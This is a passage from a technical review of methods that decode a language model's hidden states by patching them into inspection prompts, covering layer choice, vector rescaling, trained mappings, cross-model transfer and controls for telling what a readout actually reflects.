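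Decoding was less successful when the state came from a late layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards the model only for predicting the next token. In "the United States declared war", the model has to predict "declared" from the state of "States", and information about New York City doesn't help it do that. They suggest that late layers shift the state towards the next token and make other information about the subject harder to reach. As evidence, they cite Hernandez and colleagues, who extracted attributes with linear maps and found that the maps stayed accurate in the late layers only when the attribute was also the next token.

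Success was also lower for late target layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute this to placeholder contamination, but there may be a second reason. By a late layer, the state of "x" probably contains information from the words "The largest city in", gathered through attention, and the patch overwrites the whole state. The few remaining layers would then have to gather that information again and also find the answer.

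In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) drew a similar map for questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They inserted the state of "Imagine" into the few-shot description prompt from *Patchscopes* and checked whether the output named John Lennon. In Llama 2 13B, the successes clustered at early and late source layers, but the late ones occurred almost only when the state went in after the final layer, which is roughly the logit lens. In these cases, the output step could still produce the name from the late state, but the model couldn't describe it when the state went in at a lower layer, as one would expect if late states mainly serve to produce the next token. The map gives each pair of source and target layers' share of all successes, not its success rate.

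### When later source layers work better

In contrast, Chen and colleagues' text-game readouts improved with later source layers. Their questions depended on a particular story, while the attribute questions asked about general knowledge of a subject, which may be accessible in much earlier layers. This may not fully explain the difference, because the two experiments also used different models and prompts, and Chen and colleagues gave the model two possible answers.

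*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tested a trained decoder on states from layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 33 of Qwen3-4B. Performance generally improved from the early to the middle layers and was best around the middle-to-late ones. This result may not hold for untrained readouts, because a trained decoder can learn to read late states.

Chen and colleagues also varied the target layer on the text-game task. Accuracy was generally higher when they inserted the state before layer 20 of the 70B model, roughly the first quarter of the network, than when they inserted it later. They suggest that after a late insertion, too few layers remain to move the information to the last token. The result supports early insertion in general, not layer 3 specifically. The prompt also had a long stretch of text after the placeholder, so later insertion may also work with a prompt that ends at the placeholder.

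### Repairing two-step answers

The choice of layers can also decide whether patching corrects a wrong answer. Models sometimes answer each step of a two-step question correctly but fail when the steps are combined. Ghandeharioun and colleagues generated 1,104 two-step questions, including the one about the creator of Visual Basic Script, and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B could complete each step separately. Patching the state that stands for the company into "The current CEO of" lets the model use its own answer to the first step as the subject of the second.

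This gave the right answer for 23 of the 46 questions (50%), compared with 9 (19.57%) for the plain question and 35.71% when the prompt began "Let's think step by step." The last figure doesn't match any whole number out of 46, so that baseline may have covered a slightly different set of questions.

The comparison is biased towards patching, because a question counted as solved if any of the 1,600 layer pairs produced the answer, while each baseline had one attempt. The step-by-step baseline also had only 20 tokens to reason and answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and note that it relies on knowing how the questions were built. The 50% is best read as the most that patching could achieve on these questions if the best layer pair were chosen for each one.

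Most of the successful patches went into target layers 6 to 16, and they came from nearly all source layers. Pairs with $\ell^* \leq \ell$ worked better on average. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late insertion fails because by then the model has already processed "The current CEO of" without a company to apply it to.

Biran and colleagues tested this idea on a larger scale using a method they call back-patching. They ran the same question twice and, in the second run, inserted a token's state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, so that some of the model's layers processed it again. They looked at questions that a model had failed even though it could answer both steps separately. Across six models, at least one pair of layers gave the correct answer for between 32% and 66% of these questions. A 40-layer model has up to 780 such pairs, so each question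 could get up to 780 attempts.

Some of these corrections may come from the disturbance alone, as in the random-direction test of Mehrafarin and colleagues. Biran and colleagues also report that accuracy stayed at 100% on questions the model had already answered correctly, but under the same counting rule, this shows only that at least one layer pair left each answer intact. They say back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions unless someone can choose the layers in advance.

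The best source and target layers depended on which token's state was back-patched. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching the state of the first step's last token ("Imagine" in the example) worked best from low source layers, where the model resolves the first step. Back-patching the state of the whole question's last token worked best from high source layers into low target layers.

### Why a change across layers is hard to interpret

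A readout can change from one source layer to the next because the state's content has changed, because the same content has become harder to read, or because the target layer has moved along with the source layer. The sequence of readouts is therefore not necessarily a record of what the model computes. The following map, with invented accuracies in percent for a 32-layer model, shows how moving both layers together can mislead.

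| Source layer | Insert at layer 4 | Insert at layer 16 | Insert at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| 16 | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| 28 | 70 | 40 | 8 |

When every state is inserted at layer 4, the scores are 60%, 75% and 70%, so the information is still there late in the network. The same-layer rule gives 60%, 65% and 8%, which might lead someone to conclude that the model discards the information late in the network. A low score at one target layer is therefore weak evidence that a state lacks the information.

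In the real maps for GPT-J, late states also did worse at early target layers, so the cause must lie at least partly in the states. Probes can help to tell whether content is lost or just harder to read. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that patching beat a probe at early source layers, and that almost all the cases where the probe did better came from late layers. On those tasks, the late states still carried information about the attribute, but patching had become worse at extracting it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that a more expressive mapping function might recover it, but they didn't test this.

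The earliest layer at which an answer appears in a readout is just as hard to interpret. In Llama 2 13B, Biran and colleagues found that the intermediate answer first appeared in readouts from the end of the first step at layer 7.7 on average, and the final answer in readouts from the end of the question at layer 16.9. They concluded that the model solves the steps in order, and that the second step can fail because the later layers lack the necessary facts. On this account, back-patching works because it returns the state to layers that have those facts.

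Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, repeated the analysis with GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions of up to four steps. On four-step questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.24 on average, before the first intermediate answer became readable at the subject's token, at layer 5.61. They propose that the model recalls likely answers from the whole context in its early layers and selects among them later. Under this alternative explanation, back-patching would succeed by restoring the early recall.

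The order of the layers is uncertain evidence for either account. Liu and colleagues warn that readouts from early layers are noisy and can contain the right name by chance. A measure based on the earliest success is especially sensitive to this, because one lucky readout sets its value. They reran the analysis with filters based on sentence similarity, and the reversal on Llama 3's four-step questions remained. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but a readable answer in an early layer doesn't prove that the model uses it.

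### A procedure for choosing the layers

The safest way to choose a pair is to test candidates on examples with known answers before decoding any unknown state:

1. Collect examples that resemble the cases of interest, with the same kind of question and the same token position. Keep only those the model answers correctly when asked directly, because otherwise a failed readout may just mean that the model doesn't know the answer.
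2. Divide the examples into a selection set and a test set, with no subject in both.
3. Try a coarse grid of pairs on the selection set. Every fourth layer of a 32-layer model gives 64 pairs instead of 1,024.
4. Search more finely around the best region. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* did this for its trained method on Llama 3.1 8B. The coarse map pointed to source layer 10 and target layer 4, and the finer search settled on layers 12 and 2.
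5. Choose one pair for all examples, by average accuracy. Prefer a pair whose neighbours also do well, since an isolated peak may be due to luck.
6. Run that pair once on the test set and report the result, together with the score for states taken from unrelated subjects.

The separate test set matters because the best of many pairs looks better than it is. If all 64 pairs gave the right answer half the time and their errors were independent, the best pair would typically score about 75% on 20 selection examples. Neighbouring layers probably make similar errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

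A fair comparison of source layers keeps the target layer fixed or selects the best target layer for each source layer in the same way. Questions about what a text says also need a separate test of source and target layers, because the layers that worked for general facts about a subject may be too early for them.

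## What has to be done to the vector before it is inserted?

The norm of a hidden state depends on the layer and model it comes from. If the state is inserted into a different layer or model, its norm may therefore be much larger or smaller than the norms of the states around it. Researchers can correct this with the mapping function $f$, which most of the experiments so far left as the identity.

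### The size problem

Each block normalises its input but adds its output to the unnormalised stream, so an output of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. The stream tends to get longer with depth because it is a running sum whose terms rarely cancel out. A state is therefore usually too long when inserted at an earlier layer than it came from, and too short when inserted at a later one.

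Suppose the states at the target layer have length 6 and the saved vector has length 60. Suppose also that each of the next ten updates has length 2 and is at right angles to the state and to the other updates. The sum of the ten updates then has length $2\sqrt{10} \approx 6.3$. The table shows how far the updates turn vectors of three lengths, and how much of the final state's squared length comes from the inserted vector.

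| Length when inserted | Turned by one update | Turned by ten updates | Share from the inserted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2° | 6° | 99% |
| 6 | 18° | 47° | 47% |
| 0.6 | 73° | 85° | 1% |

At length 60, the layers' updates barely change the state. If one layer retrieved "New York City" from a state that represents the United States, the result would be a tiny part of the total. At length 0.6, the state after ten updates consists almost entirely of what the layers added. The first block still responds to the vector's direction, because normalisation scales it up, but the vector makes up less and less of the input to later blocks.

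The correction is to multiply the long vector by $6/60 = 0.1$ and the short one by $6/0.6 = 10$.

### Leaving the vector alone, or matching its length

Inserting the vector unchanged (the identity map) is reasonable when the source and target layers are the same, since its length is then about right. It is riskier in SelfIE, which inserts hidden states from late layers at layer 3 without rescaling them, because the next layers can change such long vectors only slightly.

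Norm matching gives the vector the length of the state it replaces:

$$f(h) = \frac{\lVert \bar{h}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}\,h,$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the placeholder's own state at the target layer. This requires no training or tuning. It does assume that the usual length is also the best one for a readout, which isn't obvious. In ordinary text, information about a subject is spread over many tokens, whereas a readout has to get everything from the inserted vector. A vector somewhat longer than usual might therefore work better.

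### Searching for a scale

The alternative is to try several values of a factor $\alpha$ in $f(h) = \alpha h$ and compare the readouts. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* cites 2024 work by Kharlapenko and colleagues that tested this on features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's states. The best $\alpha$ varied between vectors, and most vectors gave accurate descriptions only within a narrow range. Outside this range the descriptions were still fluent, so a reader could not tell from the text that they were wrong.

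For example, AE Studio's researchers took the event-handling feature that produced the readout about a mound of earth, inserted it at three lengths, and asked Llama 3.3 70B what it meant. To score each description, they had the model write short conversations that fitted it and measured what percentage activated the feature. At length 1, the readout described a mound of earth and scored 0%. At length 2, it described a device that reports an event and scored 17%. At length 3, it described a formal meeting and scored 3%. They picked this example because it was striking, so the gap between scores is probably larger than usual.

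This kind of scoring works because a feature either activates on a new text or doesn't, but a hidden state taken from a single sentence can't be tested this way. Someone who tries ten values of $\alpha$ and keeps the most sensible readout may be choosing the one that matches their expectations.

### Amplification

*Superscopes* (2025) applies the same idea to the outputs of single MLP blocks, which the usual method almost never decodes. For "ppers", the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers", the layer-5 MLP output gave "Chemical Compound" at $\alpha = 3$, "Rock band" at $\alpha = 9$ and "Band from California" at $\alpha = 12$. *Superscopes* proposes that MLP outputs contain meaningful features that are too weak for the model to detect without amplification.

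Amplifying an MLP output before inserting it probably works mainly by correcting a size mismatch. An MLP output is a single update to the stream, so it is normally much shorter than a whole hidden state. In the worked example, the updates had length 2 and the states length 6, so a factor of 3 would have made up the difference. Multiplying a vector by 12 strengthens all its features equally, so a weak feature stays just as weak compared with the others, and the next block normalises its input anyway. But the multiplication does make the vector longer compared with later updates.

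*Superscopes* also amplifies whole hidden states. For "Alexander the Great", the unscaled readouts at layers 4 and 5 described Barack Obama and were correct only from layer 6. With $\alpha = 3$, the layer-4 state gave "Ancient Greek king" and the layer-5 state gave "Ancient Greek king of Macedon". The layer at which a name first becomes readable can therefore depend on the scale. This is another reason not to treat that layer as the one where the model resolves the name.

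The evidence for amplification is thin. Much of it comes from a few short, famous phrases. In the larger comparison, the researchers could choose from at least five values of $\alpha$ for the amplified method but had only one for the unamplified baseline. They counted a readout as successful if its sentence similarity score was above 0.3, a threshold they chose after looking at their results. The software that picks the best $\alpha$ also relies on similarity scores, which compare the readout with a reference text, so it favours readouts that match what the researcher already has in mind.

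### Training the mapping

Instead of searching for a scale, AE Studio's researchers trained $f$ on pairs of vectors and written descriptions. They kept the model's own weights frozen and adjusted $f$ so that the model would produce the matching description when a vector was inserted.

The pairs came from sparse autoencoder features with automatically generated labels and from 49,637 topic vectors. To make the topic vectors, the researchers ran the model on prompts such as "Tell me about factorials", saved a state from layer 19 and subtracted the average over all topics. They scaled every vector to length 1 and inserted it in place of the placeholder's embedding. The "identity" in their comparison is therefore a vector of length 1, whereas SelfIE uses the raw hidden state.

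The table compares several forms of $f$ on Llama 3.1 8B by their loss on vectors held out of training, where lower is better.

| Mapping | Formula | Parameters | Loss, features | Loss, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | $h$ | 0 | 4.83 | 3.86 |
| Scale only | $\alpha h$ | 1 | 4.54 | 3.52 |
| Scale and bias | $\alpha h + b$ | 4,097 | 1.79 | 1.37 |
| Low-rank and bias | $UV^\top h + b$ | 528,000 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
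| Scale, low-rank and bias | $\alpha h + UV^\top h + b$ | 528,000 | **1.62** | 1.21 |
| Full affine | $Wh + b$ | 16.8 million | 1.74 | **1.16** |

In the low-rank versions, $V^\top$ reduces the vector to 64 numbers and $U$ turns these back into a full-size vector. This lets the mapping treat some directions differently from others, with far fewer parameters than a full matrix.

A single learned scale barely reduces the loss. This agrees with the finding that the best scale varies between vectors, but it also suggests that length isn't the main obstacle. Most of the improvement comes from the bias, which is the same for every vector, so the loss is a poor measure of how much of a vector's content gets through. A low-rank mapping that keeps only four numbers from each feature vector still reached a loss of 2.00, although four numbers can't encode much of a feature's meaning.

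The full affine map did best on topics but overfitted on features, where its loss was 0.64 in training and 1.74 on held-out vectors. AE Studio explains this by noting that over 90% of the variation in the topic vectors lies in about 200 of the 4,096 dimensions, which limits the transformations the matrix can learn from them. The features spread over nearly all the dimensions, so the matrix can memorise each one. Topics had about 17 descriptions each and features had one, so the researchers also tested whether the number of labels explained the difference. The map still didn't overfit badly with one label per topic, and it still overfitted with six per feature.

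### Does a trained mapping work on other vectors?

A mapping that works only on the type of vector it was trained on would be of little use for decoding new states. The next table shows how some of the mappings did on both types. For features, it gives the percentage of newly written texts that activated the feature. For topics, it gives the percentage of cases in which the readout was closest to the correct topic out of about 50,000.

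| Mapping | Trained on | Features | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.1 | 1.3 |
| Scale and bias | Features | 46.1 | 8.7 |
| Scale, low-rank and bias | Features | 44.6 | 0.8 |
| Scale and bias | Topics | 39.3 | 79.4 |
| Full affine | Topics | 22.1 | 93.7 |

The full affine map found the most topics, but it did worse on features than no mapping. The scale-and-bias map transferred better in both directions. A mapping with few parameters seems safer when the states to be decoded differ from the training data, as they usually will.

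Each method had six attempts, each at a different vector length, and a topic counted as found if any of the six readouts matched it. With one attempt, the full affine map found 82.9% of topics and the untrained method found 0.04%. The gap is very large in both versions of the test, but the single-attempt result is closer to what a researcher who doesn't know the answer could achieve.

The vector's length still matters after training, because it sets the balance between the vector and the bias. In the experiment with labels in capital letters, all the readouts were in capitals at a scale of 0.5, and almost none were at 5.5. Accuracy was 13% at 0.5 and 25% at 5.5, with a peak of 43% in between. The description is generic if the vector is too short, and the readout loses the trained format if it is too long. With too long a vector, the event-handling feature came out as a preposition.

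One mapping may be enough for all layers. A scale-and-bias mapping trained on features from all 32 layers scored 65.7%, compared with 64.7% for 32 mappings trained on one layer each and 41.0% for the untrained method. Every vector was scaled to length 1, which removes the differences in length between layers. The result therefore doesn't show whether one mapping would work for raw states, but it suggests that the remaining differences don't need a separate correction for each layer.

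Features and topic vectors are unusually clean, whereas an ordinary hidden state mixes many kinds of information. To test ordinary states, AE Studio used 500 two-step questions that the model answered correctly without writing out its reasoning. One asks where the author of *The Republic* was born, so the model has to identify Plato first. The researchers looked for the intermediate name in readouts from every layer and about 20 tokens. With the scale-and-bias mapping trained on topics, the name appeared in at least one readout for 91.0% of questions, against 56.4% without training. These figures are generous because each question had about 6,400 readouts. On questions where both methods succeeded, 4.3% of the trained readouts contained the name, compared with 0.4% of the untrained ones.

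Methods such as LatentQA (2024) go further and fine-tune the decoding model instead of setting the mapping by hand. AE Studio compared its mappings with a small version of Activation Oracles, which also fine-tunes the decoder. The fine-tuned decoder found 81.6% of topics, compared with 82.9% for the full affine map. On a second set of features, it scored 62.3%, compared with 59.2% for the scale-and-bias map. On these tests, fine-tuning gave little or no advantage over training $f$ alone.

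### Inserting a state into a different model

A second model may use different directions for the same content, so patching between models usually requires a learned map. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted affine maps, which adjust the vector's length, direction and average together, and reached a next-token precision of up to 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia. These maps can be large: from Vicuna 7B to Vicuna 13B, the matrix alone has about 21 million entries for each pair of layers.

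In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tested whether a small model could pass its reasoning to a larger one through its hidden states. They gave Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M the same context and question, then replaced the larger model's states, about two thirds of the way through the network, with translated states from the smaller one. They inserted these states into the task itself rather than into an inspection prompt.

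The linear map reproduced the direction of the real states well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. But Zhang and Xin had trained it on states scaled to length 1, so the translated vectors had an average length of about 0.85, while the larger model's own states had a length of about 68.70. They therefore also tested a version with the length corrected. The table shows how often the answers to 396 questions contained the correct word or phrase.

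| What happened to the larger model's states | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8 |
| Replaced with the model's own states, as a check | 8.8 |
| A small translated vector added | 9.3 |
| Partly replaced with translated states | 4.9 |
| Replaced with translated states, length corrected | 0.8 |
| Replaced with translated states, length uncorrected | 0.3 |
| Replaced with zeros | 0.3 |
| Replaced with random vectors of the right length | 0.0 |

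Adding a small vector made no reliable difference. Replacing the states clearly harmed the model, cutting its right answers from 35 to one, and correcting the states' length raised the number only to three. Because the untouched model answered only 35 questions correctly, the task left little room to detect a benefit.

Zhang and Xin conclude that length contributes only marginally to the failure. But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because they corrected the length of vectors that were also wrong in other ways. Shrinking the larger model's own states to length 0.85 would show what the wrong length does by itself. The worked example suggests that the damage would be severe, since inserting a vector 80 times too short is almost the same as inserting none. So a roughly correct length is probably necessary, but Zhang and Xin's result shows that it isn't sufficient.

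The direction of the translated states must have been wrong in some way that mattered, despite the similarity of 0.97. If most states at a layer share a large common component, a map could score well by getting this component right and still miss what distinguishes one question from another. For example, if 97% of a state's length lay along the shared direction, a map that always output that direction would have a similarity of 0.97 and carry no information. Zhang and Xin's map probably captured more than that, since it also explained 88% of the variance, but an average over all dimensions doesn't show whether it preserved the ones that later layers depend on. The inserted states also have to resemble the distribution of states those layers normally process. The bias in AE Studio's mappings may help by moving every vector closer to a region that the model can handle.

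The two cross-model results don't contradict each other. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted one vector into an otherwise intact prompt, used much larger models, and could choose the best pair of layers, which usually meant inserting the vector at an early layer. Zhang and Xin replaced a whole prompt's states at one layer, fixed in advance.

Maps between models can be improved by drawing on more than one source layer. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a network that builds each layer of one model from a mixture of the other model's layers, with input-dependent weights. They tested it on 42 ordered pairs of models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. When mapping a smaller model to a larger one, it scored 0.81 on nearest-neighbour retrieval, against 0.69 for the best method that paired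 layers in a fixed way. Restricting each layer to a single source layer made the results worse, which suggests that the usual affine map between two chosen layers misses some information. They used the maps to transfer probes and steering vectors, which are vectors added to a model's states to change its behaviour. A readout is a harder test, because the receiving model has to continue computing from the translated state and turn it into text.

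## How can one tell what came from the hidden state and what the model added?

The model does further computation to turn a hidden state into text, and this can add content that wasn't in the state. Choosing the token, layers, prompt and vector length well makes readouts more accurate on average, but it doesn't show which words of a particular readout came from the hidden state.

### Three claims about a readout

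Suppose a researcher saves the state of "Curie" from "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891", inserts it into "Tell me facts about X", and the model writes that she won two Nobel Prizes. The researcher might draw any of three conclusions, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it means here | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The state contains the information | The vector itself encodes the prizes | Correct readouts of facts that the model couldn't know or guess |
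| The later layers can produce the information from the state | Given this vector, the rest of the model arrives at the prizes | The readout, with a check that the prompt alone doesn't produce it |
| The model used the information in the original run | The prizes affected how the model continued the sentence about Paris | A change in the original output when researchers alter the state |

The readout alone shows only that the later layers can produce the information. The vector may just identify Curie, and later layers may supply the prizes from what they learned about her in training. The readout would look the same if the vector itself encoded the prizes. The model may also have continued the original sentence with "to study physics" without using information about the prizes.

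It is easier to show that a state contains a fact when that fact appears only in the source text. If an invented story gives Curie a red bicycle and the readout mentions it, general knowledge is an unlikely source. The later layers have no access to the story, so that detail must have come through the vector.

Researchers have to intervene in the original run to show that the model used the information. Decoding by patching intervenes only in the inspection run, so it shows what caused the readout, not the original output. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* about lenses, which they call observational. They trained lenses for six reading points in every layer, applied them to prompt injection, multi-step questions and toxic text, and found that the components where a behaviour was most visible were not necessarily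 those where an intervention changed it most.

### Where added text comes from

Some of the added text comes from the inspection prompt. A request for a summary produces phrases such as "The message is about", and a question with two options tends to produce one of them even if the vector is meaningless. Other added text follows from words the model has already generated. After writing "Marie Curie", the model can add "a physicist" without using the vector again.

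The reading model's general knowledge can also override what the vector contains, as in the purple broccoli test by Gong and colleagues. They compared nouns that have a strong colour association in the model with nouns that don't. Readouts gave the colour from the source text 18.84% less often on average for nouns with a strong association, and the decrease ranged from 11.84% to 28.47%.

They traced these expectations to an open reproduction of Llama's training text, where they counted how often each colour occurs with each noun. On Llama 3.2 1B, each one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between a noun's two most common colours multiplied the odds of a strong expectation by about 9.3. The gap was still a weak predictor overall, with an AUROC of 0.62, so word counts explain only part of the bias.

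### The relevancy score

Chen and colleagues noticed that a model often keeps writing after it describes the vector. If a readout is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector might encode the whole statement or only the mountain. They designed a relevancy score to tell these cases apart.

Let $I$ be the inspection prompt, $h$ the inserted vector and $t_1, t_2, \dots$ the tokens of the readout. The model generates token $t_i$ with probability $P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h)$, where $t_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. This probability depends on the prompt, the earlier tokens and the vector. To isolate the vector's effect, one keeps the prompt and the earlier tokens fixed and leaves the placeholder's own state in place:

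$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}).$$

The score therefore measures the patch's effect on each word. It needs only one extra run without the patch, because the model can compute the probability of every token in the finished readout at once. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Token | With the vector | Without it | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
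| Mount | 0.61 | 0.01 | **0.60** |
| Everest | 0.95 | 0.30 | **0.65** |
| is | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| a | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| popular | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| tourist | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| attraction | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.01 |

The scores suggest that the vector encodes Mount Everest and that the model added most of the rest. But the vector made "popular" five times as likely. The difference is only 0.04 because both probabilities are small, so dividing them instead of subtracting would show the effect more clearly.

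A low score doesn't prove that the vector lacks the information. If the model had a 0.90 chance of writing "Everest" after "Mount" without the vector, the score for "Everest" would be 0.05, even though the vector identifies the mountain. The score is higher for the word that first reveals something than for words that follow predictably from it.

A high score doesn't prove that the vector contains the information. If the state for "France" is patched into "The capital of X is" in place of X, "Paris" gets a high score even if a later layer supplied the city. The score identifies text that comes from the prompt or from earlier words, but not knowledge that the vector triggers in later layers. It also compares the vector only with the placeholder, so it can't show whether a different vector would have had the same effect.

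### Correcting for the model's expectations

Gong and colleagues use a similar subtraction to change the readout itself. Their method, Bias Alignment through Logit Recalibration (BALOR), runs the patched prompt alongside a second prompt in which the noun replaces the placeholder, such as "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" This second prompt contains no patch, so its scores reflect only what the model expects. If $l$ stands for the scores (logits) from the patched prompt and $l^*$ for those from the unpatched one, the model chooses its next token from

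$$\mathrm{softmax}\left((1+\alpha)\,l - \alpha\,l^*\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the patched prompt gives green 3 and purple 2, while the unpatched prompt gives green 4 and purple 1. The vector has reduced green's lead from 3 to 1 without reversing it. With $\alpha = 1$, green gets $2 \times 3 - 4 = 2$ and purple gets $2 \times 2 - 1 = 3$, so the readout becomes "purple".

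The more stable version of BALOR, which adds each chosen token to both prompts, gave the attribute from the source text more often than plain patching in 31 of 32 combinations of model, task and prompt format. In the other combination, both methods did so 50% of the time. On the colour task with the few-shot prompt, Llama 2 7B's rate rose from 5% to 52%.

In all these cases, though, the correct answer was the one that was less likely under the model's prior. If an uninformative vector left green and purple tied at 2, the correction would give green 0 and purple 3, and the method would seem to have recovered the purple. Tests on source texts that mention a green broccoli, or no colour at all, would show how often this happens. The gains with the few-shot prompt are better evidence, because the model can name any colour there, so moving it away from green doesn't leave purple as the only alternative.

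### Controls and what they rule out

Researchers can rule out other explanations by changing one part of the procedure at a time.

| Control | What to do | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | Run the inspection prompt with the placeholder's own state | The prompt produces the answer by itself |
| Random vector | Insert random directions with the same length as the real state | Any disturbance of that size produces the answer |
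| Unrelated state | Insert a state from a different text, at the same layer and kind of position | Any real hidden state produces the answer |
| Several prompts | Reword the question and reorder the options | The answer depends on one wording |
| Known answers | Test the same kind of question where the content is known | The method is unreliable for this kind of question |

Comparing against one random vector isn't enough, because some random directions have large effects by chance. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 20 to check a related technique, which adds vectors to a model's states to improve its detection of pneumonia in chest X-rays. In one model, CheXOne, all three chosen vectors performed within or near the range of the random ones, so simply disturbing the states could explain much of their apparent benefit. When Mehrafarin and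 colleagues ran a similar check on written solutions, random directions reproduced only about a fifth of the successes.

Unrelated states are a stricter control than random vectors, which don't resemble anything the model normally processes and may just produce nonsense. Zhang and Xin gave each question the translated states of another question with the same prompt length. Thirteen of their 396 questions had no partner of equal length and received their own states back, so they repeated the test on the other 383. Accuracy stayed just as low.

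An even stricter test uses a source text that differs in just one fact. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give the example of "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". If both states lead to "someone lent a book", the readouts have the topic right but carry no information about who lent it. To measure this, a separate language model answers a question using only a readout, and the score is

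$$\log\frac{p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{readout of the right text})}{p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{readout of the similar text})}.$$

For the trained decoders in their study, this score was roughly 0.6 to 1.1 at the start of the main training phase and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred updates. By then, the correct answer was typically 3 to 11 times as probable with the right readout. The same measure would work for untrained readouts.

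Any control needs as many attempts as the real hidden state. In their attribute experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted a readout as correct if patching into any of GPT-J's 28 target layers produced the answer, so a fair comparison would also try an unrelated state at all 28.

The labels used as known answers can be wrong. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* found that for 30 of 4,541 features in one set and 87 of 3,243 in another, the existing labels never led to a text that activated the feature, while some of the model's descriptions did so ten times out of ten. A comparison with the labels would have counted those descriptions as errors.

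### The TextWorld test

The main quantitative test of SelfIE uses 3,400 text-game cases with known answers. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the player is in a bedroom with an antique trunk and "a closed wooden door leading east", and the model has to identify whether the door is open or closed. The source prompt repeats the object's name after the story, so the state can draw on everything in it.

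The design controls for much of what the model could add. The inspection prompt lists the two options in random order, and neither the object nor the story alone predicts the answer. A model that relied on general expectations about doors would be right about half the time, and so would one that received an unrelated state. Accuracy above 50% therefore has to come from the inserted vector, which is good evidence that the states contain information about the story. The test doesn't show whether the model used that information in the original run. It also doesn't always require the model to follow a sequence of events, since the published story states that the door is closed.

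Chen and colleagues describe the result as recovering 60% to 80% of the information about the objects, but a choice between two options makes this too generous. Suppose the model reads the answer from the vector in a share $k$ of cases and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2a - 1.$$

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to reading the answer in 20% of cases, and an accuracy of 80% corresponds to 60%.

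The SelfIE paper also trained linear probes on up to 9,500 cases. Each probe used a trained matrix to compare the object's hidden state with vectors for two statements, such as "the wooden door is closed" and "the wooden door is open", and picked the closer match. SelfIE did about as well as a probe trained on 100 examples. That is useful when no labels exist, but it isn't a demanding standard, because 100 examples can determine very little of the matrix. Hidden states in Llama 2 70B have 8,192 numbers, so a full matrix has about 67 million entries.

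### What survives in newer tests

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tested untrained patching on open-ended questions with known answers. They took the last token's hidden state from each of 1,560 texts of up to 64 tokens, including encyclopedia articles, news and chat messages. They asked one question about each text's main idea and one about a detail, and another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The table compares methods in which a model decodes its own states, each at the source layer that did best on separate validation texts.

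| Method | Training | Llama 3.1 8B: answered | Score | Mistral Small 24B: answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | None | 98.9% | 0.03 | 99.5% | 0.02 |
| SelfIE | None | 97.9% | 0.12 | 97.5% | 0.04 |
| Activation Oracles | Yes | 99.9% | 0.42 | 100% | 0.50 |
| LatentQA | Yes | 100% | 0.48 | 100% | 0.52 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | Yes | 92.9% | 0.61 | 92.8% | 0.59 |

The untrained methods almost always gave an answer and were almost always wrong, so getting an answer is no evidence that it is right. The trained methods scored much higher on the same states, which suggests that the states contained much information that the untrained methods missed. But the trained decoders had learned from 165,760 texts of the same kinds, and this comparison doesn't include their scores without a vector, so part of their advantage may be good guessing. The untrained methods are also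 very sensitive to the prompt and the vector length, so better choices of either might have improved their results.

Untrained patching has held up better in some other tests. In Pochinkov and colleagues' paragraph experiment, patched states produced text much closer in meaning to the original than a blank prompt did. The results of Mehrafarin and colleagues' patches depended mostly on the state's direction, though the model could also see the question. However, untrained patching scored low in the broccoli test, and in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* it did no better than a model that just read the source text.

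Trained decoders still invent details. Lek and colleagues examined four decoders released by Anthropic, which had learned to describe a state so that a second model could reconstruct it from the description. A language model that saw only the descriptions correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties of the source text, such as its topic or tense. But when another model split the descriptions into single claims and checked each one against the source, 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Some unsupported claims may be guesses about what comes next, which a hidden state can legitimately represent, but others are errors. In one example, from their own retrained decoder or a released one for Qwen, the source says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly says that the passage gives someone's real name, but suggests Kristopher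 Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

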